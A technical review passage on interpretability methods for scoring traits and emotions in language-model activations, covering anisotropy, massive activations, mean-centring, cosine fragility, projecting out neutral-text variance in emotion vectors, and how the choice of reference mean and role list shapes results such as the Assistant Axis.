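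On the nine crowded encoders, the best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with the labels by 0.055. On the ten that were not crowded, the improvement was a negligible 0.001. The best measures on the crowded encoders limit the influence of any one coordinate, for example by comparing the rank order of the entries instead of their values. Most plain language models were crowded, while most embedding models trained for similarity search were not. For Qwen 2.5-7B, which several trait studies use, replacing cosine improved the correlation by 0.067.

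Parupudi then deleted the ten directions of largest variance, much as Mu and Viswanath had done. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while deleting ten random directions had little effect on the advantage of the other measures. On the other encoders, deleting the top directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because those directions carried information about meaning. Trait researchers use a related step, removing the main axes of variation in neutral text from a trait direction, which also risks removing meaningful information.

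One of the eighteen alternatives was the correlation between two vectors, which is their cosine after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries. This subtracts the same number from every coordinate of a vector, unlike centering on a reference mean, which subtracts each coordinate's average over texts. Using correlation changed the results by at most 0.0002.

### Very large activations at particular tokens

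Large language models have an even more lopsided feature called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them in the Llama and Qwen families. They occur in the intermediate layers, in a few coordinates and at a few tokens, and are often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) adds that the coordinates are fixed, the values are nearly constant, and the tokens are mostly delimiters or the first token in the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the discovery to Timkey and van Schijndel's work on GPT-2.

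Massive activations seem to have a function. Many later tokens direct a large share of their attention at the first token, which carries little information, and the massive activation there works like a built-in bias for the attention part of the layer. Massive activations do not form when researchers add explicit bias parameters to the architecture, but other design changes have been less successful at preventing them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the outlier formed again inside that channel. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), so many layers are affected because one layer produces the massive activation and the residual stream carries it unchanged through the middle of the model.

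Averaging activations over all the tokens in a text can make a trait score depend on the text's length. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate and all other tokens have 0 there. The average is then 20 over a 100-token text and 10 over a 200-token text. Subtracting a fixed reference mean can't correct for this because the error varies with length. If the trait direction has any weight on that coordinate, short texts will get systematically different scores from long ones. Averaging over the response alone, as many trait studies do, leaves out the first token of the prompt, though delimiters inside the response could still distort the average.

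### Whether all transformers are anisotropic

An early explanation for anisotropy was that a few tokens are very common and most are rare, and that training on such uneven token frequencies pushes the vectors together. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) tested this on character-level models, which rare tokens should affect much less, and found anisotropy there too. Transformers for speech had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for vision models were mixed, and one model, MiT, appeared to be isotropic throughout.

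Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, concluded from this kind of evidence that anisotropy might be inherent to the architecture. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, replied with a counterexample from language modelling. The large Pythia models are isotropic, and Machina and Mercer found that training had tuned their final normalisation step to make them so. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (ICML 2026) follows Pythia and two other model families through training and still describes anisotropy as inherent.

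The Pythia models show that the shared offset is not inherent to transformers, if "inherent" means that every transformer must have it. It is less clear whether this finding is relevant to trait scores, since researchers usually read activations from the middle layers, before the final normalisation.

The problem also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running internal state. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging each sentence's token outputs instead gave an average cosine of 0.453. Ten sentences is a small sample, but a gap this large means that a model has no single degree of anisotropy. Anyone computing cosines should measure the baseline at the same layer, with the same pooling and on similar text.

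### Why an average activation mostly recovers the offset

Some researchers would like to get a direction from a single set of examples, without choosing a contrast. The obvious method is to average the activations on texts that show the behaviour and use the result. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why this works badly. They write the activation for text $i$ as

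$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behaviour, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the text shows it, $b$ is the common offset and $v_i$ is noise. If the noise averages to zero, the mean over many texts approaches

$$\mu_{\text{target}} \to \alpha f + b$$

where $\alpha$ is the average strength. More examples reduce the noise but leave $b$ untouched, and $b$ is usually much larger than $\alpha f$. In the running example, the mean under trait-promoting prompts is (101, 4, 4), and the offset coordinate makes up 99.7% of its squared length. Along that direction, one more unit of the trait would raise a score by 0.04, and one more unit of offset would raise it by 1.

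Jorgensen and colleagues estimate $b$ by averaging activations on a sample of general training text, and subtract it:

$$f \approx \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}}$$

The length of the result doesn't matter here, since researchers choose the steering strength separately. They call the method mean-centring.

In their clearest demonstration, they had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres, averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations for each genre, and listed the five vocabulary entries with the largest dot product with each average.

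| Genre | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
| Science fiction | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

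Without centering, the three lists are identical. Entries such as "sorce" are pieces of words. A researcher who saw only the fantasy list might have made up an explanation for why fantasy is "fateful" and "immense".

Centering also improved steering. In one experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues added a vector made from affectionate text to GPT-2 Small's activations while it completed toxic comments. The centered vector gave less toxic and more positive completions than the uncentered one. In another experiment, they used function vectors, which represent tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating English into French. A simple way to make a function vector is to average activations on prompts that contain worked examples of the task. They added these vectors to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and measured accuracy on six tasks without any examples in the prompt. At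 layer 15, centering raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the capitals and translation tasks, and the other four improved only a little.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that centering did not help at every layer of GPT-J. Changes in anisotropy from layer to layer, measured by the average cosine between activations, did not predict where it would help. They had expected centering to help most where the offset is largest, and they report this result as a limitation without identifying the cause. By the same measure, GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX were strongly anisotropic, and the Llama 2 models were much less so.

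The average cosine may be the wrong thing to measure. It gives the size of the offset, but the harm from adding offset to an activation depends on how the later layers respond to it. Parupudi's results suggest a related problem for similarity measures. The share of variance in one coordinate predicted the gain from replacing cosine better than the average cosine between random pairs did, with linear correlations of 0.95 and 0.69, though the gap was smaller for rank correlations.

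Mean-centring is also less new than it appears, because $\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}}$ is a mean difference with general text as the contrast set. It therefore keeps everything else that distinguishes the two sets. The stories were all at most ten lines long and written by GPT-3.5, while the general text came from web pages, so each genre vector presumably also partly represents short stories by GPT-3.5. This is missing from the equations because they treat the noise as averaging to zero, which is false for anything that the target texts share besides the behaviour.

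Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that methods based on opposites, such as "love" minus "hate", center activations implicitly. They are right about a plain difference, because the offset cancels. But the offset remains in the activations the researcher later scores, and in any average used without subtracting another.

### Why cosine similarity is more fragile than the dot product

Replacing the reference mean $m$ with another one, $m'$, changes a projection score by a fixed amount:

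$$(h - m') \cdot u = (h - m) \cdot u - (m' - m) \cdot u$$

The last term doesn't contain $h$, so the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay as they were.

Some researchers prefer angles to distances because angles ignore length. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which detects harmful prompts from their activations, gives the usual reasons: activations get longer with depth, and distances mix up what a text is about with how intense it is. But the angle between two activations depends on the origin it is measured from, and centering uses the reference mean as that origin.

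Dividing a projection by the length of the centered activation gives a cosine:

$$\cos = \frac{(h - m) \cdot u}{\lVert h - m \rVert}$$

Now $m$ appears in the denominator too, so changing it rescales each response's length by a different factor. The table shows the effect on two responses from the running example, using the direction from trait-promoting minus trait-opposing responses.

| Reference mean | Dot product, (100, 3, 0) | Dot product, (100, 1, 2) | Cosine, (100, 3, 0) | Cosine, (100, 1, 2) |
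|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.50 | 19.50 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Trait-opposing responses | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Neutral corpus | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The responses' dot products are equal in every row. By cosine, the second response scores higher with one reference mean and lower with the other, although the responses and the direction are unchanged. When the default responses are the reference, the second response equals the reference mean, so its centered length is zero and its cosine is undefined. Ordinary responses in a trait study are close to the reference mean, so their centered lengths are near zero and their cosines are unstable.

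Cosines between two averages are just as sensitive. The means under trait-promoting and trait-opposing prompts, (101, 4, 4) and (100, 0, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Subtracting their midpoint gives (0.5, 2, 2) and (−0.5, −2, −2), which have a cosine of −1. Neither value is very informative about the trait. The first mostly reflects the offset, and the second is −1 for any two different vectors, because subtracting their midpoint leaves them equal and opposite. Centering on the default responses gives −0.84, and centering on the neutral corpus gives 0.68. A claim that two states are "nearly identical" or "opposite" in activation space is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference mean.

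The largest measured effect of a shared offset comes from image models. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared metrics for deciding whether a description such as "has a red wing" fits a particular neuron. Each metric compares the neuron's activations over many images with labels marking which images show the feature. A good metric scores correct descriptions higher than wrong ones. They added 1 to every activation of the tested neurons in a model trained on bird photographs, then repeated the comparison.

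After the change, the performance of cosine similarity fell from 99.07% to 0.93% according to the paper's text, but from 0.8985 to 0.0443 according to its table. The discrepancy is odd, but in both versions a metric that had been among the best became nearly useless. Every other metric kept exactly the same score, including correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean and which stayed at 0.888.

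The added 1 makes no functional difference to the network, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, because the next layer could absorb it into its own constants. But it moves each neuron's vector of activations closer to the direction (1, 1, 1, …), so cosine similarity favours descriptions that fit almost every image. These vectors have one entry per image, whereas an activation vector has one entry per coordinate at a single layer, so the size of the collapse doesn't carry over to trait scores. The same algebra applies, though, because in both cases a constant that carries no information about the concept affects both the dot product and the vector lengths.

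Centering can make results worse, even for cosines. *Readable, Faithful, Used* compared the similarity between demographic groups in a model's activations with their similarity in survey data. Subtracting the overall mean raised the correlation across all groups from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group the study checked, such as combinations of age and political party. In one type, the correlation fell from 0.455 to 0.375. The task depended on comparisons within a type, so the study kept the raw activations.

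This may be because each type of group has its own offset, which the overall mean doesn't match. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found separate offsets for text and images in UniAR, a model that produces both. In its middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. Even after the researchers centered on the overall mean, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. The happy-minus-sad directions from text and from images still had a cosine of 0.47, because each difference cancels the offset of its own medium. In a projection score, the offsets don't cancel when the reference mean comes from one kind of input and the activation from another.

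## Removing neutral-text variation from a direction

Centering removes what is the same in every activation, but it leaves features that vary from text to text, such as length or formality, and these may happen to differ between two sets of examples. Some researchers therefore also measure how activations vary across text without the trait, then remove that variation from the trait direction. Much of the recent work that does this follows Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which included the Tylenol example.

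### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a neighbour's plan for a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. Every emotion has the same topics, so the effect of topic mostly cancels out.

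The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The model had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue and setting, but it could still use other words associated with the emotion.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

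$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

$\mu_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$. The subtraction removes the common offset and anything else the stories share, such as being short fiction by Sonnet 4.5. It also affects how similar the emotions look.

The resulting vectors still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, or main axes of variation. They kept the top components, enough to explain 50% of the variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector:

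$$v'_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the components, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Each term in the sum is the part of the emotion vector that lies along one component. The vectors before this step are the raw vectors, and those after it are the cleaned ones.

Researchers don't need to remove the components from each new activation if they have removed them from the vector, because the dot product is the same whether they remove them from the vector or the activation.

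*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reprints Anthropic's prompt for the neutral text. The prompt specifies dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, seeded by the same 100 topics, with a mix of programming tasks, factual questions and practical advice. Neither speaker may express any feeling or even say "Great question!".

### What the step can and cannot remove

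In the running example, the mean difference (1, 4, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the trait axis. The table shows the effect of deleting one component, which depends on how the neutral text varies.

| Main variation in the neutral text | Component | Direction after removal | Cosine with trait axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 4, 0) | 0.97 |
| Common offset | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 4) | 0.71 |
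| Style and trait together | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.64, −0.48) | 0.50 |

Removing the top components of neutral-text variation works as intended when the texts vary mainly in style. If the texts are all similar in style, style is not among the top components and the confound stays in the direction. If the trait varies along with style in the supposedly neutral text, the step removes most of the trait and makes the direction worse.

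The step chooses what to remove by how much it varies in the neutral text, which is only a rough guide to what is irrelevant. Anthropic's neutral dialogues presumably vary a lot between code and prose, but they contain few descriptions of pounding hearts, so the step can hardly remove a feature that responds to them. The stories probably contain many, because they had to show emotion through physical sensations. In Hollowell's replication, sixteen cleaned vectors for fear-related emotions still picked out many of the same passages from a large collection of documents, and behaved like "a single racing-heart detector".

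The opposite risk is that text without emotion still varies in politeness, urgency and certainty, and some of that variation may lie along the same directions as emotion.

### Tests with and without the step

Anthropic says in a note that the projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in the scores, but that its qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. The note gives no figures.

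Hollowell reports figures for the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model. The base version has had no training as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories or neutral transcripts, so Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues from the original prompts. The projection removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. If a vector loses 18% of its squared length, the cosine similarity between its raw and cleaned versions is √0.82, or about 0.91.

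A random direction would lose much less than the emotion vectors did. If each dialogue contributes one average activation, 500 dialogues have at most 499 components, so the largest 250 hold at least half the variance. Deleting 250 of Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would remove about 5% of a random direction's squared length. The emotion vectors therefore overlap with the ways neutral dialogue varies. The overlap doesn't show whether the deleted part was a confound or part of the emotion.

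Cleaning the vectors barely changed the main results. Hollowell compared the two leading components of the 171 vectors with human ratings of 45 of the emotions. The correlation with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) rose from 0.68 with the raw vectors to 0.72 with the cleaned ones, and the correlation with arousal (how activated a person feels) rose from 0.62 to 0.67. These differences are small for a sample of 45 emotions, since the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

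Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a much larger effect. They used two small Qwen 2.5 models and GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each of eight emotions, they subtracted the average of the other seven, then projected out the components of 12,810 comments labelled neutral. They also built a valence direction by subtracting the four negative emotions from the four positive ones, and compared it with a direction for positive versus negative sentiment in tweets.

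| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC for recognising one emotion | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Cosine of valence direction with sentiment direction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Effect of steering along the valence direction | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment accuracy of a classifier given all eight scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

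The steering effect is the change in how strongly the model prefers the answer "positive" to "negative" for a tweet. The raw valence direction had less effect than the most effective of 50 random directions, and the cleaned one had more. The AUC is an average over all layers. The other rows come from a single layer, which Khan and colleagues chose for how well the cleaned directions recognised emotions there, so those rows may slightly favour the cleaned directions.

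The step mattered much more here than in Gemma, probably because one component explained more than 99% of the variance on neutral comments at the layers Khan and colleagues studied. They do not identify this component, but text length is a plausible candidate. They averaged over all the tokens of each comment, including the first, where a massive activation would make the average depend on the comment's length. Anthropic and Hollowell skipped the first 49 tokens, so this problem would have had little effect on their raw vectors. Reddit comments in GoEmotions are too short for that cutoff, but repeating the experiment without the first token would be an easy way to test this explanation.

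The classifier in the last row did not benefit from cleaning because it can cancel out the component without it, whatever the component is. Suppose the raw score for joy is $j + 3L$ and the raw score for gratitude is $g + 2L$, where $L$ is a nuisance such as length. If $L$ is large, neither score is much use by itself. But twice the first score minus three times the second is $2j - 3g$, which doesn't contain $L$. A classifier trained on all eight scores can find combinations like this one, but a researcher who reads only the joy score cannot. Cleaning is therefore more valuable for trait scores, which people usually read one at a time, than for trained classifiers.

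The slight fall in accuracy, which also appeared on a set of film reviews, may mean that the deleted component contained a little information about sentiment. The evidence is weak because the differences are under one percentage point.

### The threshold and the choice of neutral text

The number of components that a 50% threshold removes depends on how the variance is distributed. In the layers that Khan and colleagues studied, the first component alone exceeded the threshold, and any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed only that component. The result is therefore stable within that range at those layers. This is little evidence of stability in models where the variance is spread over many components, because each increase in the threshold removes more of them. Khan and colleagues did not run a full test of different thresholds.

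Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the recipe to base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. One test built emotion vectors from the models' token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text. Three components were enough to reach 50% in these embeddings, and removing them strongly affected valence in the smaller models.

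| Correlation with human ratings, from embeddings | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, 2B and 9B models | 0.03 to 0.07 | about 0.5 |
| Valence, 27B models | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| Arousal, all six models | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.18 |

A researcher using the raw vectors would have concluded that the smaller models' embeddings contain almost no information about valence along their main axis, but all three sizes look alike with the cleaned vectors. The correlation with arousal fell, so cleaning doesn't raise every correlation. Cleaning may have removed real information about arousal, or a feature of the stories that happened to go with the ratings. Hollowell did not measure what the removed components contain, but suggests word frequency, length and formatting.

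Hollowell also looked for the layer at which an emotion vector starts to promote its own word, such as "happy", in the model's output vocabulary. A layer passed the test if the typical emotion word ranked among the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. The four smaller models passed from the first layer, but both 27B models passed only from layer 23 of 46. To check whether the choice of neutral dialogues mattered, Hollowell redrew them and repeated the projection 500 times, and these results stayed the same in every draw. Without the projection, the instruction-tuned 2B model no longer passed at the first layer.

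The 500 redraws show that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual dialogues. But all the draws contained the same kind of dialogue, so they can't show what would happen with neutral news reports or neutral fiction. Testing those genres would be more informative, because changing the genre changes which features vary.

Other studies have used different neutral text but have not isolated its effect. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared how emotions change over the course of real and simulated witness testimony. They built vectors for 23 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and projected out the components of 250 neutral stories. Using stories for both the emotional and the neutral text seems sensible, since the two sets should vary in many of the same incidental ways.

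After the projection, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23 on new stories. Vetticaden and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 12, but 12 is the rank expected by chance, and they give no figure for the raw vectors. The result shows that the projected vectors can distinguish emotions in stories like those used to build them, but not how much the projection contributed. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), a full-scale reproduction in the same Llama model, does not show this either, because it keeps the projection throughout.

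*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) used far less text, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Forty texts can define at most 39 components, and a few unusual stories could easily change the directions of those components. The paper also doesn't mention subtracting the mean across emotions from each emotion's average activation before the projection. Omitting this step would affect cosines between the vectors, but the paper's main analysis was a principal component analysis, which normally includes subtracting the mean.

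Van der Ben and colleagues had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. The highest correlation with valence at any layer was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. For arousal, the highest correlations were 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's stories, and 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. The researchers suspect that Gemma's emotional stories contain more signs of arousal. But each model also wrote its own neutral stories, so the components removed also differed between the two sets.

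Separating these explanations would require combining one model's emotional stories with the other's neutral ones. Hollowell's *Gemma Emotion Vectors* publishes the raw and cleaned vectors for all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B, so researchers can apply a different neutral set to the same raw vectors without regenerating the stories.

Even with a well-chosen neutral set, removing its principal components does not give the scores a meaningful zero. The components describe how activations vary around their average, so removing them can leave the average in place. Hollowell saw this problem with twelve short scenarios, each meant to suggest one emotion without naming it. With plain projection, the intended emotion did not rank first for any scenario, because some emotion vectors scored high on every scenario and others scored low on all of them. After Hollowell subtracted each emotion's average score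 across the scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell treats this as only suggestive, because the subtraction was added after the planned test had failed.

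## Choosing the reference mean that sets zero

Once the researcher has chosen a trait direction, the reference mean determines where zero lies. The table below uses the running example and the direction found by subtracting the average trait-opposing response from the average trait-promoting response. It gives the scores of the average default response, (100, 1, 2), and the average trait-promoting response, (101, 4, 4), for each of five reference means.

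| Reference mean | Default response | Trait-promoting response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.50 | 23.15 | 1.19 |
| Neutral corpus | 3.13 | 6.79 | 2.17 |
| Trait-opposing responses | 2.09 | 5.74 | 2.75 |
| Midpoint of promoting and opposing | −0.78 | 2.87 | −3.67 |
| Default responses | 0 | 3.66 | undefined |

The default response and the direction are the same in every row, but depending on the reference, a researcher could describe the model as having the trait, lacking it or being neutral.

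### What a constant change of reference alters

Replacing the reference mean $m$ with $m'$ subtracts the same number, $k = (m' - m) \cdot u$, from every score. The ranking, the AUC and the gaps between scores therefore stay the same, and the two responses in the table differ by 3.66 in every row. Correlations don't change either, because they are computed from each score's distance from the average, and the average also shifts by $k$.

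A different reference can change any result that depends on where zero is. A score changes sign if it lies between 0 and $k$. Ratios and percentages also change, so a claim like "three times as sycophantic" has no clear meaning until someone justifies the choice of zero. For example, the trait-promoting prompts raise the score by 19% with no reference and by 175% with the trait-opposing responses as the reference.

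Fixed thresholds are the most likely to cause trouble in practice. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at any score above 3. With the trait-opposing reference, the default response scores 2.09 and raises no alarm. If someone switches to the neutral corpus without changing the threshold, the same response scores 3.13 and sets off the alarm. The switch raises every score by 1.04, so raising the threshold to 4.04 would restore the old behaviour.

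These results hold only if the researcher subtracts the same reference from every response, rather than a separate one for each language, model or prompt.

### What zero means with each reference

With no reference, a positive score means the activation lies on the positive side of the origin, which is not evidence of the trait. The sign of the score depends mostly on the common offset. In the running example, the trait-promoting responses have a slightly larger offset than the trait-opposing ones (101 compared with 100), so the direction has a small weight on that coordinate. The default response has an offset of 100, so this weight contributes 17.4 of its score of 19.5. If the trait-promoting responses had an offset of 99 instead, the direction would point along (−1, 4, 4), the default response would score −15.3, and even the trait-promoting responses would average −11.7.

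The negative altruism scores that Sun and Zhang reported from raw projections have this problem. They built the altruism direction by having Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. The model then played six economic games, giving 50 responses per game under each instruction and another 50 with no instruction. Projections were higher under altruistic instructions than under selfish ones, and subtracting any constant reference would preserve that order.

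Sun and Zhang suggest that the model is self-interested by default, and two of their other results support this better than the sign of the projection does. A judge model rated the default responses as low in altruism, and when the model had $100 to share with another player, it gave away $15 on average. Neither result depends on where the projection has its zero.

*Neural Transparency*, which also used raw projections, found that shorter system prompts tended to score higher. A designer who shortens a chatbot's instructions might therefore see a trait appear on the display even if their meaning has hardly changed. Subtracting a constant would move the zero but would not remove the dependence on length. A reference mean computed from neutral prompts of the same length might remove it.

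With trait-opposing responses as the reference, a positive score means only that a response lies further along the direction than the model's average response when prompted to suppress the trait. Responses that don't show the trait can therefore score positive. For example, if the suppressing prompts asked for harsh criticism, a polite, honest answer will probably have a positive sycophancy score.

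The midpoint gives a more balanced comparison. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations under trait-promoting and trait-opposing prompts, and let $m$ be the point halfway between them. Expanding the squares gives

$$2\,(h - m)\cdot(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \lVert h - \mu^- \rVert^2 - \lVert h - \mu^+ \rVert^2$$

so a score is positive exactly when the activation is closer to the trait-promoting average than to the trait-opposing one. The default response has squared distances of 14 and 5 from the two averages, which is why it scores below zero.

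However, the midpoint depends on how forceful the prompts were. Suppose the researcher replaces the trait-promoting prompts with stronger ones, and their average moves from (101, 4, 4) to (102, 8, 8). The direction stays the same, but the midpoint moves to (101, 4, 4), and the default response's score falls from −0.78 to −3.66 even though the model is no less sycophantic. A negative score against the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the trait, especially if the trait-promoting prompts asked for a caricature.

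With a neutral corpus as the reference, the score includes every difference between the response and the corpus that lies partly along the trait direction. The default response scores 3.13 even though it and the corpus both have a trait coordinate of 1. Writing style contributes 2.79 and the offset contributes 0.35. The corpus is neutral in trait content but can still differ from a chat response in other ways. A researcher can test for this by scoring ordinary chat responses that human readers judge free of the trait. If those responses also score around 3, the corpus is a poor zero for chat.

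If the reference mean comes from the model's default responses, zero represents its usual behaviour. This works well for detecting change, such as after a long conversation or a new system prompt. It cannot show whether the usual behaviour is sycophantic, because a model's default responses average zero by construction, whether the model is very sycophantic or blunt.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues placed default behaviour at one end of their scale instead of at zero. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under each of a role's five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default, each model answered the same questions once without a system prompt and four times with prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

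Lu and colleagues used a judge model to sort the role responses by how fully the tested model had taken on the role. They separated full role-play from partial role-play, in which the model still identified itself as an AI. They averaged the middle-layer activations over response tokens, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They then subtracted the average role vector from each one and computed the principal components. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance among roles.

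The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bard and ghost, to roles like reviewer and consultant. When Lu and colleagues projected the default average onto it, the average landed just 3% of the roles' range from the end. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end.

This led them to define the Assistant Axis as

$$a = d - \bar r$$

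where $d$ is the average default activation and $\bar r$ is the average of the fully role-played vectors. The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of every model, and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the component. The two are clearly related but are not the same direction.

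The default average always scores higher than the average role on this axis, whatever the model or the list of roles. Their difference, projected onto the axis, is

$$(d - \bar r) \cdot \frac{d - \bar r}{\lVert d - \bar r \rVert} = \lVert d - \bar r \rVert$$

which can't be negative. The default's position on the first component is a real finding, because Lu and colleagues computed that component without the default responses. (They did include the partial role-play vectors, in which the model still called itself an AI. These may have helped to make resemblance to the assistant the largest source of variation.)

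Llama 3.1 70B is an exception to this finding. Its default did not land at one end of the first component, and the component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. Because the first component may represent something else in another model, Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages. That is sensible advice for steering, but it has a drawback for measurement, because the difference of averages yields an "Assistant Axis" in every model, including those where resemblance to the assistant is not the main way that personas differ.

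Lu and colleagues measured activations on 18,777 assistant responses from real chatbot conversations to see how much persona matters in ordinary use. The persona components together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. The Assistant Axis alone presumably explains a smaller share.

A low score on the axis means that a response is closer to the average role than the default is, which can be harmless. The angel and demon roles were similarly far from the default, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis measures departure from usual behaviour, and it correlates moderately with later harm because some departures are dangerous.

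### How the axis depends on the list of roles

The roles affect the axis through $\bar r$, so a different list could give a different axis. Lu and colleagues say their list is likely incomplete. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so a researcher doesn't need hundreds of roles to get nearly the same direction. But the smaller list was a random sample of the original, with roughly the same mixture of characters, so the test doesn't show how a different mixture would affect the axis.

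Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used such a list in *The Granularity Axis*. They chose 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent up to a World Bank president, and used the same 240 questions. In Qwen3-8B, the first component explained 52.6% of the variance among roles and had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles. However, that direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

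The default response now scored close to the middle level in Qwen3-8B and close to the fourth of the five levels in the small Llama model, rather than at an extreme. Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis in Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also studied, and again found the default near the middle level. Whether the same model's default behaviour is at the edge of the main axis of variation or near the middle therefore depends on the list of roles.

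The two studies are compatible. Lu and colleagues also found a contrast between individual and collective roles, as the second component in Qwen and Llama. Their list contained many ghosts and tricksters, so it varied more in departure from the assistant, while a list of parents, administrators and central bankers varies more in social scale. A claim that the default is "at one end of persona space" therefore describes the default relative to the particular set of characters it was compared with.

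The same applies to studies that use the average persona as a reference. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the average over all its personas from each persona vector, so zero is the average of those personas. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds its own version of the axis by giving the model neutral prompts with and without role-play instructions. It appropriately uses this axis only as a measurement scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant persona.

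Yoo and colleagues also used the same method with prompts translated into 30 languages, building a separate axis for each. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.886 with each other, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the gap between Swahili and English.

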